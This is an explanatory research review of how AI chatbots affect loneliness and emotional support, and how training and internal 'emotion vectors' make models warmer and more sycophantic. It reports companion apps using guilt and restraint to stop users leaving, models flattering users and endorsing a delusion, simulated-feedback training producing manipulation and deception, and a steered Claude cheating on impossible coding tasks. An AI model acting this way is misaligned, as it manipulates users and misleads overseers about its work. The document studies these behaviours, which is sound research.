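*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter trial at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people discussed relationship problems with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The model had access to earlier conversations, a profile of the user from a questionnaire, or neither. During a pilot, the researchers noticed the model escalating the emotional content of conversations and added instructions to prevent this, so the main trial tested a deliberately calmer model than the original.

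Closeness grew by about 0.15 points a day in all three groups. Repetition apparently mattered more than whether the model knew anything about the user. This agrees with Kirk and colleagues' finding that memory had little effect.

People became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice if their model had no information about them or had access to their earlier chats, but not if they were in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a file of facts seems more like a machine and is therefore a less natural substitute for a friend, which is plausible but speculative. The study also had no group without AI, so answering questions about advice every day for a week could have caused some of the decline.

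### Companion apps

People worry most about companion apps, but these have had fewer good trials than general assistants. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial by Guingrich and Graziano in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with a companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. A month later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

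People who wanted social connection saw the companion as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it had more influence on their dealings with other people. But these participants were paid and assigned a companion. Someone who seeks one out, for example after a divorce, may respond differently.

Almost all of these trials recruited general samples for short daily sessions, so their reassuring averages can't show what happened in the deaths that have led to lawsuits, or what happens to the small number of people who use chatbots most intensely.

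### Feeling better straight away

AI support helps people feel better within minutes, sometimes more than human support does. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies with 1,233 participants, published in the journal *Emotion* that July. Participants read comforting messages about everyday upsets, such as being passed over for promotion, without being told whether a person or a chatbot had written them. The chatbots' messages worked better than the human ones for anger and fear, and equally well for sadness.

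The advantage came from practical advice. The preprint *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On* reports separate experiments on validation and on "actionable support", meaning specific things to try. Adding or removing validation made no difference to how helpful the messages were, while specific suggestions made them more helpful no matter who had written them. This somewhat complicates the therapists' complaint that chatbots give advice too soon. Someone furious about a messy kitchen may just need a way to calm down, but someone with a long-standing problem may have already tried the obvious suggestions.

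*Managing Anger* (2026) found that validation does matter when added to a chatbot that helps people reinterpret whatever made them angry. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, anger fell by 1.18 points with validation and 0.92 without. In the human versions, it fell by 1.49 and 1.24. This may conflict with the Manchester result partly because people find it easier to accept being told to see a situation differently by someone who has first acknowledged their anger, whereas a breathing exercise doesn't require them to change their mind.

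Models are also good at reinterpreting unpleasant situations. In *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, GPT-4 wrote better reframings than trained people did. Paying people for quality made them spend longer on the task but didn't narrow the gap.

None of these experiments tracked people afterwards. Judging by the longer trials, a message might ease someone's anger at first but make no difference by bedtime. Some kinds of help also can't be given in a written message. Sarah Walker, who co-wrote the Manchester study, says of a friend who suggests a walk, "We don't just suggest the walk, we go on it."

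### What real conversations can show

In 2025, Anthropic searched about 4.5 million randomly sampled conversations for those in which people came to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons, including relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. *Emotional AI?* (Ticong, 2025) reports that 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%, met this definition, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all chats.

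Anthropic found that users' messages tended to become more positive as these conversations went on. It measured the sentiment people expressed in writing, and said this wasn't a measure of wellbeing. The headline of Ticong's article, "Claude Makes Users Feel Better as They Chat", overstates this finding.

A user's messages can easily become more positive without the user feeling better. A conversation might begin with "I can't face going in tomorrow" and end with "ok thanks, that helps". A classifier will score the second message as more positive even if the user is only being polite and lies awake all night. People also tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, so some would have felt better after half an hour anyway. The study also had no comparison group of people who wrote in a diary or rang a friend.

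Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of these conversations. Ticong suggests that this low resistance may have helped lift users' mood, and it may well have. But a user whose mood improves because Claude agreed that her sister is selfish would also count as a success on this measure.

### Which comes first, loneliness or heavy use?

Loneliness can lead to heavy chatbot use because a chatbot is available at any hour, and people with nobody to talk to have the most reason to use one. Heavy use could also cause loneliness. Evenings spent with a chatbot leave less time for other people, and if the chatbot relieves just enough of the discomfort of being alone, a person may stop making the effort to see anyone. Loneliness and heavy use could then increase each other. Or something else could cause both, such as a bereavement, a move to a new city or depression.

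A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Repeated surveys do better. Suppose researchers measure loneliness (L) and chatbot use (U) in January and again in May, and fit two equations:

L(May) = a × L(January) + b × U(January)

U(May) = c × U(January) + d × L(January)

If *b* is positive, people who used chatbots more in January became lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If *d* is positive, lonelier people later used chatbots more. Both can be positive at once. This is a cross-lagged panel model, which Akbulut and colleagues recommend for studying how closeness and disclosure affect each other.

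Following people over time still doesn't rule out a third cause behind both chatbot use and loneliness. Someone whose marriage is failing in January may already be talking to a chatbot every night, then become much lonelier after the separation in May. In the analysis, part of that loneliness would look like an effect of the chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This could be because chatbots displace human company or because people's social lives were already shrinking.

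Ibrahim and colleagues dealt with the third cause by randomly assigning some people a chatbot and others none, but their trial measures the effect of the light use that researchers ask for. Researchers could study heavier use by encouraging a randomly chosen group to use the chatbot more. If daily reminders raised average use from 10 minutes a day to 20, and people who got them finished 0.05 points lonelier than people who didn't, the effect would be 0.05 divided by 10, or 0.005 points per daily minute. This calculation works only if the reminders affect loneliness through use alone. The engaging voice in the trial by Fang and colleagues can't serve as the encouragement because, although it made people talk for longer, a friendly voice might also affect loneliness directly.

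A third option is to recruit people who already use chatbots heavily and pay a random half to stop for a month, as economists have done with Facebook. This design would cover the people of most concern at the level of use they chose, but it would need careful safeguards because some of them may have no other support.

Researchers would also have to measure more than one outcome. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) covers research in *Psychology & Marketing* suggesting that a companion can do both to the same user. If researchers asked only about mood, they would count a man who feels calmer every evening as a success and miss that he has stopped answering his friends' messages.

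### When a companion won't say goodbye

Some products urge people to stay when they try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. They chose this moment because users often announce that they are leaving. In ordinary use of Flourish, for example, 11.5% of conversations contained a farewell, and on some services more than 50% of very long conversations did. Appeals to stay at this point therefore reach the most engaged users most often.

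The researchers tested Flourish and five popular companion apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai and Chai) with 1,200 farewells and found six tactics. In the table, the first three examples come from the paper and the others are invented.

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "By the way I took a selfie today...Do you want to see it?" |
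| Implying that the companion will suffer | "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave" |
| Pressing the user for an answer | "Wait, why? Are you going to see someone else?" |
| Carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye | "So what should we cook tonight?" |
| Describing physical restraint | "*grabs your wrist* No, you're staying." |

The five companion apps used one of these in 37% of farewells on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, which never used any, is run as a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so its incentives differ from those of an app that earns money from advertising or in-app purchases. One contrasting example isn't enough to prove that incentives explain the difference, but it does show that a warm companion app can let users leave without using any of these.

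The apps were real, but GPT-4o played the users, so the abstract's description of the farewells as "real" is a little misleading. Each simulated user said goodbye after only four exchanges. "You're leaving already?" is a more natural response then than after two hours, so the rate could be different in longer conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 3,300 US adults in controlled chats. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Most people presumably write very little after an ordinary goodbye, so even an increase that large may amount to a few extra messages. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves, so some of the extra engagement may have been users scolding the companion. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, particularly when the wording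 was needy or coercive, so any benefit to the company may not last.

De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left out general assistants, so whether these do the same is unknown. Kirk and colleagues found that models have grown warmer, but that doesn't settle the question because they scored general relationship-seeking behaviour, not replies to goodbyes. Assistants often end a reply with an offer or a question, such as the one in the OpenAI sample about what made talking to AI feel easier for the user. This can prolong a conversation, but it is milder than pleading with someone who has said they are going to bed.

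Researchers could fairly easily test whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use emotional appeals to keep users from leaving by sending each of them the same farewells. They would need to distinguish these appeals from offers of help. If a user writes "thanks, I'm off to bed" and the assistant replies "Shall I draft that email for the morning?", the reply may delay the user by a minute, but it doesn't make them feel guilty for leaving.

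## How does training produce these shifts?

Training probably produces the change in tone at several stages. A model first learns from human writing which topics call for warmth, and later training strengthens this pattern. The evidence is better for the later stages because researchers can train one model in two ways and compare the results. These experiments show that warm example replies and feedback from users can each change a model's tone, and sometimes make it less accurate. Nobody outside the companies that train ChatGPT and Claude can say how much each cause contributes to the change in their tone.

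### Human writing

If models learn from human writing which topics call for warmth, they should be warmest on the same topics as people. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Social Sycophancy*, which compared eight models with people on 3,027 requests for personal advice. Both people and models offered the most emotional validation in replies about romantic relationships.

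However, models offered validation, which here included reassurance, in 76% of replies across all the topics, compared with 22% for people. Post-training may cause most of this difference. It may also lead models to imitate condolence letters, counselling transcripts or other human writing that is gentler than the advice in this sample. To test this, researchers would have to send the same requests to each model before and after post-training. Cheng and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so the evidence for human text as a cause is mostly indirect.

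Human writing may also link warmth with agreement. People soften bad news and tell white lies to protect friendships, so a model that learns to write more warmly may also learn to contradict people less.

### Example replies in a warmer style

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that post-training begins by training a model on ideal replies written by people or existing models. If these replies comfort users who mention a death and go straight to the formula for users with a spreadsheet problem, the model can learn both habits by imitation.

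*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026) tested what else a model learns from warm examples. The researchers took 1,617 conversations between users and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies more warmly without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the new replies: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o. The conversations ranged from technical questions to creative writing, so the models learned to be warm on all kinds of topics.

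The models answered questions with known answers before and after warmth training. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for differences between models and tasks. The Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might answer that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

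#### When the user sounds sad or holds a wrong belief

In other versions of the test, the researchers added a sentence to the question. This sentence might express a feeling, defer to the model or suggest a wrong answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| A remark deferring to the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
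| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. Sadness widened the gap between the warm and original models by 60%, while anger and happiness made no reliable difference. If a user writes that they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat, the warm model is more likely than the original to agree instead of kindly correcting them.

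The paper's abstract reports a much larger rise in errors, of 10 to 30 percentage points. None of the four task averages reaches 10, so this range can't describe the typical effect. Ibrahim and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it, but it presumably covers particular combinations of model, task and added sentence, some of which had far larger effects than the average. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warm chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate", which changes the unit from percentage points to percent. For example, a model that drops from 80% to 56% correct is 30% less accurate but has lost 24 percentage points.

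#### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers checked for other changes. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter (734 characters compared with 877), but the average rise in errors fell only to 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

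As the most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models to be "cold", using the same conversations but with replies that GPT-4o had made direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so training on these conversations didn't necessarily make a model less accurate. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, with no extra training, also tended to raise errors, but by smaller amounts and less consistently.

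#### A reply, and newer models

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the experiment lacked a model trained on the original, unaltered replies. They trained three small models on the unaltered replies from 15,870 ChatGPT conversations. On average, accuracy fell by 7 points on questions about misconceptions, 7 on trivia and 5 on medicine. Training on warm versions of the replies lowered it by about 6, 7 and 5 points. They conclude that the main problem is a mismatch between chatty training conversations and factual test questions.

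Their control is useful, but it doesn't completely rule out warmth as a cause. They trained only small models, on about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues used, so the training may have done more damage regardless of tone. The cold models in the earlier experiment were all larger.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth itself can lower scores. When they used a smaller set of examples that better matched the tests, warm training still lowered all three models' scores for honesty under pressure, by 9 to 23 points. Training that varied the tone by task lowered two of these scores by 6 and 8 points and raised the third by 20. When they instructed GPT-4o mini to be warm, its trivia score was 62%, compared with 73% under a minimal prompt. Mismatched training data can't explain that drop, because only the prompt changed.

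The two teams also got different results for emotional messages. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, honesty scores rose in all six versions of the two models they tested. Accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five of the six, partly because one model sometimes offered crisis resources instead of an answer. Therefore, the 11.9-point figure for sadness may not apply to other models and tests.

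All five models in the *Nature* paper date from 2024, and Shi and colleagues didn't test any of the strongest current ones. Newer models still tell people what they want to hear. In *FIGS* (2026), eight of them, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed between 26% and 64% of 390 scenarios that test for sycophancy. When the researchers told them to prioritise accuracy, all eight more often withheld validation the user deserved. This suggests that developers still have trouble changing warmth and sycophancy separately, though it doesn't show that warmth causes sycophancy.

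### What raters prefer

Preference training can make tone depend on topic if raters favour warmth more on some topics than on others.

#### A worked example

Developers usually train a separate reward model to predict raters' choices. It reads the user's message and a reply, then gives the reply a score, *r*. A common version assumes that the chance of a rater choosing reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

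P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose raters choose the warmer reply 60% of the time when the user is grieving, and 50% of the time when the user asks about a spreadsheet. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in score between a warm reply and a plain one:

Grief: ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

Spreadsheets: ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0

The next stage trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The number β sets the strength of that penalty. If π_ref is the probability of a reply before this training, the best possible result is

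π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)

Each reply's old probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), then everything is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the result for warm replies by the result for plain ones removes the rescaling and leaves the odds of warmth:

new odds = old odds × exp((r_warm − r_plain)/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds of a warm reply about grief rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. For spreadsheets the factor is 1, so the odds stay the same. The table shows the results for a model that began with 10% warm replies on both topics.

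| β | Odds of warmth on grief multiply by | Warm replies on grief | Warm replies on spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 87% | 10% |

This example uses invented preferences and makes strong assumptions: replies come in just two kinds, only warmth affects their scores, the reward model learns the raters' preferences perfectly, and training reaches the best possible result. Real training stops earlier, and real replies also differ in accuracy, length and much else, so the factor of 58 is not an estimate for any actual model. The example does show that a mild preference among raters can lead a model to give one kind of reply almost every time on one topic, without changing its replies on another.

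#### Does the theory predict what happens?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same mathematics to agreement with false beliefs. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so 0.1 becomes 10.) They prove that this kind of training makes a behaviour more common exactly when replies with that behaviour get higher exponentially weighted rewards. The shift also depends on the starting model. If the model almost never agrees with a particular falsehood, training has very little agreement to amplify. Likewise, human text supplies the warm replies that raters can then favour in preference training.

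They tested this on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and publicly available reward models scored them all. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. The tests did not cover grief or relationships, where there may be no correct answer for a reward model to score highly.

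#### What the public data show

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public sets of human preferences. They used an automatic grader to rate each reply from strong challenge to explicit agreement, then checked whether people preferred the more agreeable reply. The last column of the table covers cases where the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. It gives the percentage of choices favouring the more agreeable reply minus the percentage favouring the less agreeable one.

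| Dataset | Who chose | Chose the more agreeable reply | Chose the less agreeable reply | Difference when the user was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

In the remaining comparisons, the two replies were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference as weak and point out that it was often strongest where the user was right. This is fair evidence against the idea that raters simply prefer flattery. But excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 60% in the worked example. A preference that looks weak in the data could still have a large effect after training.

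That 59% may partly reflect other qualities of the agreeable replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effects of these qualities in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice, but raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. An effect of that size, which turns an even choice into a 56% preference, would still multiply the odds by about 11 in the worked example.

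The evidence closest to emotional conversations comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more hedging, but were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions. Raters seem to like comfort on personal topics, but it is less clear that they like replies that confirm the user's story. They might also reward endorsement without noticing it, since the untrained readers in the experiment by Chi and colleagues often missed it. None of these analyses compared how much raters prefer warmth on personal and practical topics, so they don't test the 60% and 50% in the example.

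### Feedback from users

Companies can also train models on feedback from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart reactions that users leave on its assistant's replies. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies. The hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave one to end a chat on a positive note. Hearts therefore provide much more information about some kinds of conversation than others.

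The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They added its score, at two different weights, to their existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to the resulting models. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. The most visible change was a "more positive and bubbly" tone. When training put too much emphasis on hearts, the model began repeating lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The researchers write in the paper's introduction that the models maintained their helpfulness and safety, but the researchers' own scores for both fell.

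Because Meta assigned users at random, the rise in hearts is good evidence that the training worked as intended. The evidence on tone is weaker because the researchers judged tone by reading examples. Still, training for hearts led the model to add affectionate goodbyes, so it clearly learned something about style from its users.

Simulations suggest that the same method could do more serious harm. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained small models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to win over with bad advice. One such user, in a therapy setting, was a pharmacist with a gambling addiction who tended to take the chatbot's words as permission to keep gambling. The models developed harmful behaviour during training.

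#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had its own problem with user ratings when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

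The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

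An invented example shows how an extra reward can have this effect even if the main one stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores an agreeing reply 0.3 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs-up reward scores it 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, training on the main reward alone cuts the odds of agreement to about a twentieth. If the main reward gets 60% of the weight and thumbs-up gets 40%, the agreeing reply comes out slightly ahead:

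0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.02

The odds of agreement now rise by about a fifth. The main reward still favours frankness, but it no longer decides the outcome.

User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. The same kind of user feedback had helped train the model, so it was poorly suited to revealing faults introduced by that training.

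OpenAI's account is valuable because outsiders rarely learn this much about a commercial model's training. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward to see whether the problem went away. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

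### Written guidelines

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI asks for an "empathetic" and "engaging" assistant in its guidelines, and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. Such documents can affect training when a model uses them to grade replies, a method Anthropic used when it retrained Claude on relationship scenarios.

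It is difficult to turn a word like "supportive" into something a grader can score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user's position. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

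The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with these instructions, and other copies with instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second, compared with 37.9% with neutral grading. The gap between the two groups grew throughout training and was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. Empathy fit the pattern less neatly, because the model trained against it also agreed slightly too often.

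These effects are modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce them. When they picked 20 other values at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. The experiment therefore shows that kind-sounding instructions can teach a model to agree inappropriately, but not how often this happens in commercial training. Good instructions don't guarantee good behaviour either, since OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update.

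### What outsiders can't check

AI companies don't publish the preference data behind their main assistants or the weights they give to different rewards. Public datasets are a poor substitute because they differ on how much people favour agreement, so nobody can safely assume that a company's own raters resemble those in any one of them. It is plausible that a company's raters prefer more warmth in replies about grief than in replies about spreadsheets, but this is an inference, as is the claim that this preference causes the shift in tone that users see.

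Some developers of fully open models release a copy after each stage of training, which lets researchers test when the tone shifts arise and what causes them. Researchers could send every copy the same practical request, with and without a sentence about a recent death, and measure how much the tone of the reply changes. If most of the difference appears before preference training begins, raters can't be its main cause.

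## What changes inside the model when the topic turns emotional?

When a user brings up something emotional, a model's internal activity changes before it starts writing its reply. Researchers at Anthropic have linked patterns of this activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to particular emotions. Another team, with some of the same members, found that three open models move away from their usual internal state in conversations that resemble therapy.

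### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer gives every token a list of numbers called an activation. Google's Gemma 2 27B, for example, has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers in each activation. Activations are temporary, unlike the numbers that training adjusts, and they depend on the earlier text. The word "party" therefore gets different numbers after a description of a happy marriage than after a description of a failing one.

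An activation is a list of numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in space. To find a direction for sadness, researchers average the activations from many sad texts, then subtract the average activation for other texts. The result is another list of numbers, or vector, that points from the other texts towards the sad ones.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers instead of thousands, with the sadness direction at (0.6, 0.8) and a token's activation at (3, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the activation's projection onto the direction, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A higher projection means that more of the sadness pattern is present.

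A high projection on sad messages doesn't prove that the model uses the direction. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. Adding the direction twice turns (3, 1) into (4.2, 2.6) and raises the projection to 4.6. If this makes the replies sadder and adding a random direction of the same size doesn't, the direction probably influences the model's tone. Kirk and colleagues used steering to make their warmer and colder versions of Llama. Fine-tuning on warm replies, by contrast, changes the model permanently.

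### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, a total of 205,200, without using the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions from each emotion's average. They also removed the main patterns in unemotional dialogues, so that the vectors would depend less on ordinary features of text.

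The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to a dangerous level, although the rest of the message stayed the same.

#### Just before the reply

The researchers then wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, and measured the vectors at the marker where Claude's reply begins. In one message the user's dog had died that morning, in another the user had forgotten their mother's birthday, and in a third the user was celebrating a daughter's first steps. The "sad" vector was more active for losses and the "happy" vector for good news, but the "loving" vector was active in all twelve. Sofroniew and colleagues connect the "loving" vector's activity with Claude's tendency to reply with empathy.

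All twelve messages were emotional, so this result alone doesn't show that the rise in "loving" is specific to emotional topics. A second set of eight messages suggests it may not be. "Loving" rose between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply in all eight cases, even when the user had only remarked that honey never spoils or complained about a boring sales report. Some of this activity probably reflects Claude's general manner as an assistant.

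Better evidence of a shift comes from two messages that differ by one word. The user says their ten-year marriage has been "really good" or "really hard" lately, then asks what to do about tomorrow's anniversary party. Both messages describe the party identically, but the "happy" vector was much more active before the reply to the "good" version. In the later layers, the difference persisted through the shared words about friends and live music. This is close to a direct test of register shift because the request stays the same while the emotional context changes, but it is only one pair of messages.

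The activity at the start of the reply also predicts the reply's emotional content. Across the second set of messages, the vectors' values at that marker had a correlation of 0.87 with their average values over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for the values at the end of the user's message. Claude therefore doesn't simply copy the user's mood into its answer.

The researchers found separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion. When they steered the model with the vector for fear in the other speaker and wrote only "Hi, Claude", its reply began, "Hello. You're safe." Vectors for intense emotions in one speaker also tended to resemble vectors for quieter emotions in the other (a correlation of −0.47). This resembles how a good nurse speaks more slowly to a panicking patient, but the correlation describes only how the vectors are arranged,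 and they came from dialogues Claude wrote.

The emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, not a lasting mood. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "sad" vector peaked where Claude described how hard it is to feel overwhelmed, while "loving" was stronger on phrases such as "I'm sorry". If Claude sounds sympathetic for an hour, the same patterns may be arising again at each step.

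### Steering towards love makes Claude more sycophantic

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with emotion vectors and tested it for sycophancy (giving in to users) and harshness (criticising them unnecessarily). Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic. Subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding the "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" vector also made it harsher, but had mixed effects on sycophancy.

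In one test, a user believes their paintings predict the future and is now afraid to paint disasters. The strongest steering added or subtracted a vector a tenth as long as a typical activation.

| Steering | Claude's reply |
|---|---|
| None | Explains coincidence and selective memory, says the fear is real and suggests talking to someone about the anxiety |
| "Loving" added (+0.1) | Calls the paintings a "profound gift" and asks what the user would love to paint next |
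| "Loving" subtracted (−0.1) | Gives much the same explanation as the unsteered reply, more bluntly and without the remark about fear |
| "Calm" subtracted (−0.1) | Swears, tells the user they are psychotic and orders them to see a psychiatrist immediately |

Subtracting the "loving" vector removed the validation from the reply, and adding it made the model endorse the delusion. These results fit the finding that warmth fine-tuning can make models agree with false beliefs. They don't prove that comfort and agreement are inseparable, because steering affects everything connected with a vector at once, and comfort and agreement were almost uncorrelated in the replies that Chi and colleagues scored.

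The effects of steering don't always show in the wording. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, raising the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 increased Claude's rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Some of the cheating transcripts still read as completely calm, so a calm tone is weak evidence that nothing has changed inside the model.

### What post-training changed

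The previous section left open whether the shift in tone comes mainly from human writing or from post-training. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, using both neutral and emotionally charged messages. The table gives the average similarity between some of the vectors and the model's activation just before its reply. A value of 1 would mean the two point in exactly the same direction, but because each is a long list of numbers, values close to zero are normal.

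| Vector | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Loving | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| Sad | −0.002 | 0.025 |
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 |

The "empathetic" vector had the highest value of all 171 both before and after post-training. Post-training strengthened it, but the biggest changes were towards sombre emotions and away from lively ones. One user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI understood them. Before post-training, the model expressed concern but also said it was "honored" by the user's trust and spoke of their "special connection". Afterwards, it called the isolation a warning sign.

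Post-training changed the vectors in much the same way for neutral and charged messages (a correlation of 0.90), although the changes were somewhat larger for the charged ones. In this model, post-training seems to have changed the general emotional tone more than it added a special response to emotional topics. This is some evidence against the idea that raters' preferences about topics like grief are the main cause of the shift. But many of the charged messages were about Claude itself, including its possible replacement, so they are a poor substitute for messages about bereavement.

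The high starting value for "empathetic" doesn't clearly show that the model's empathy came from human writing either. Before post-training, the model already described itself in one reply as "an AI assistant created by Anthropic". Its pretraining data presumably included text by or about chatbots, and the model may have learned some of its sympathy from that text.

### Does the model feel anything?

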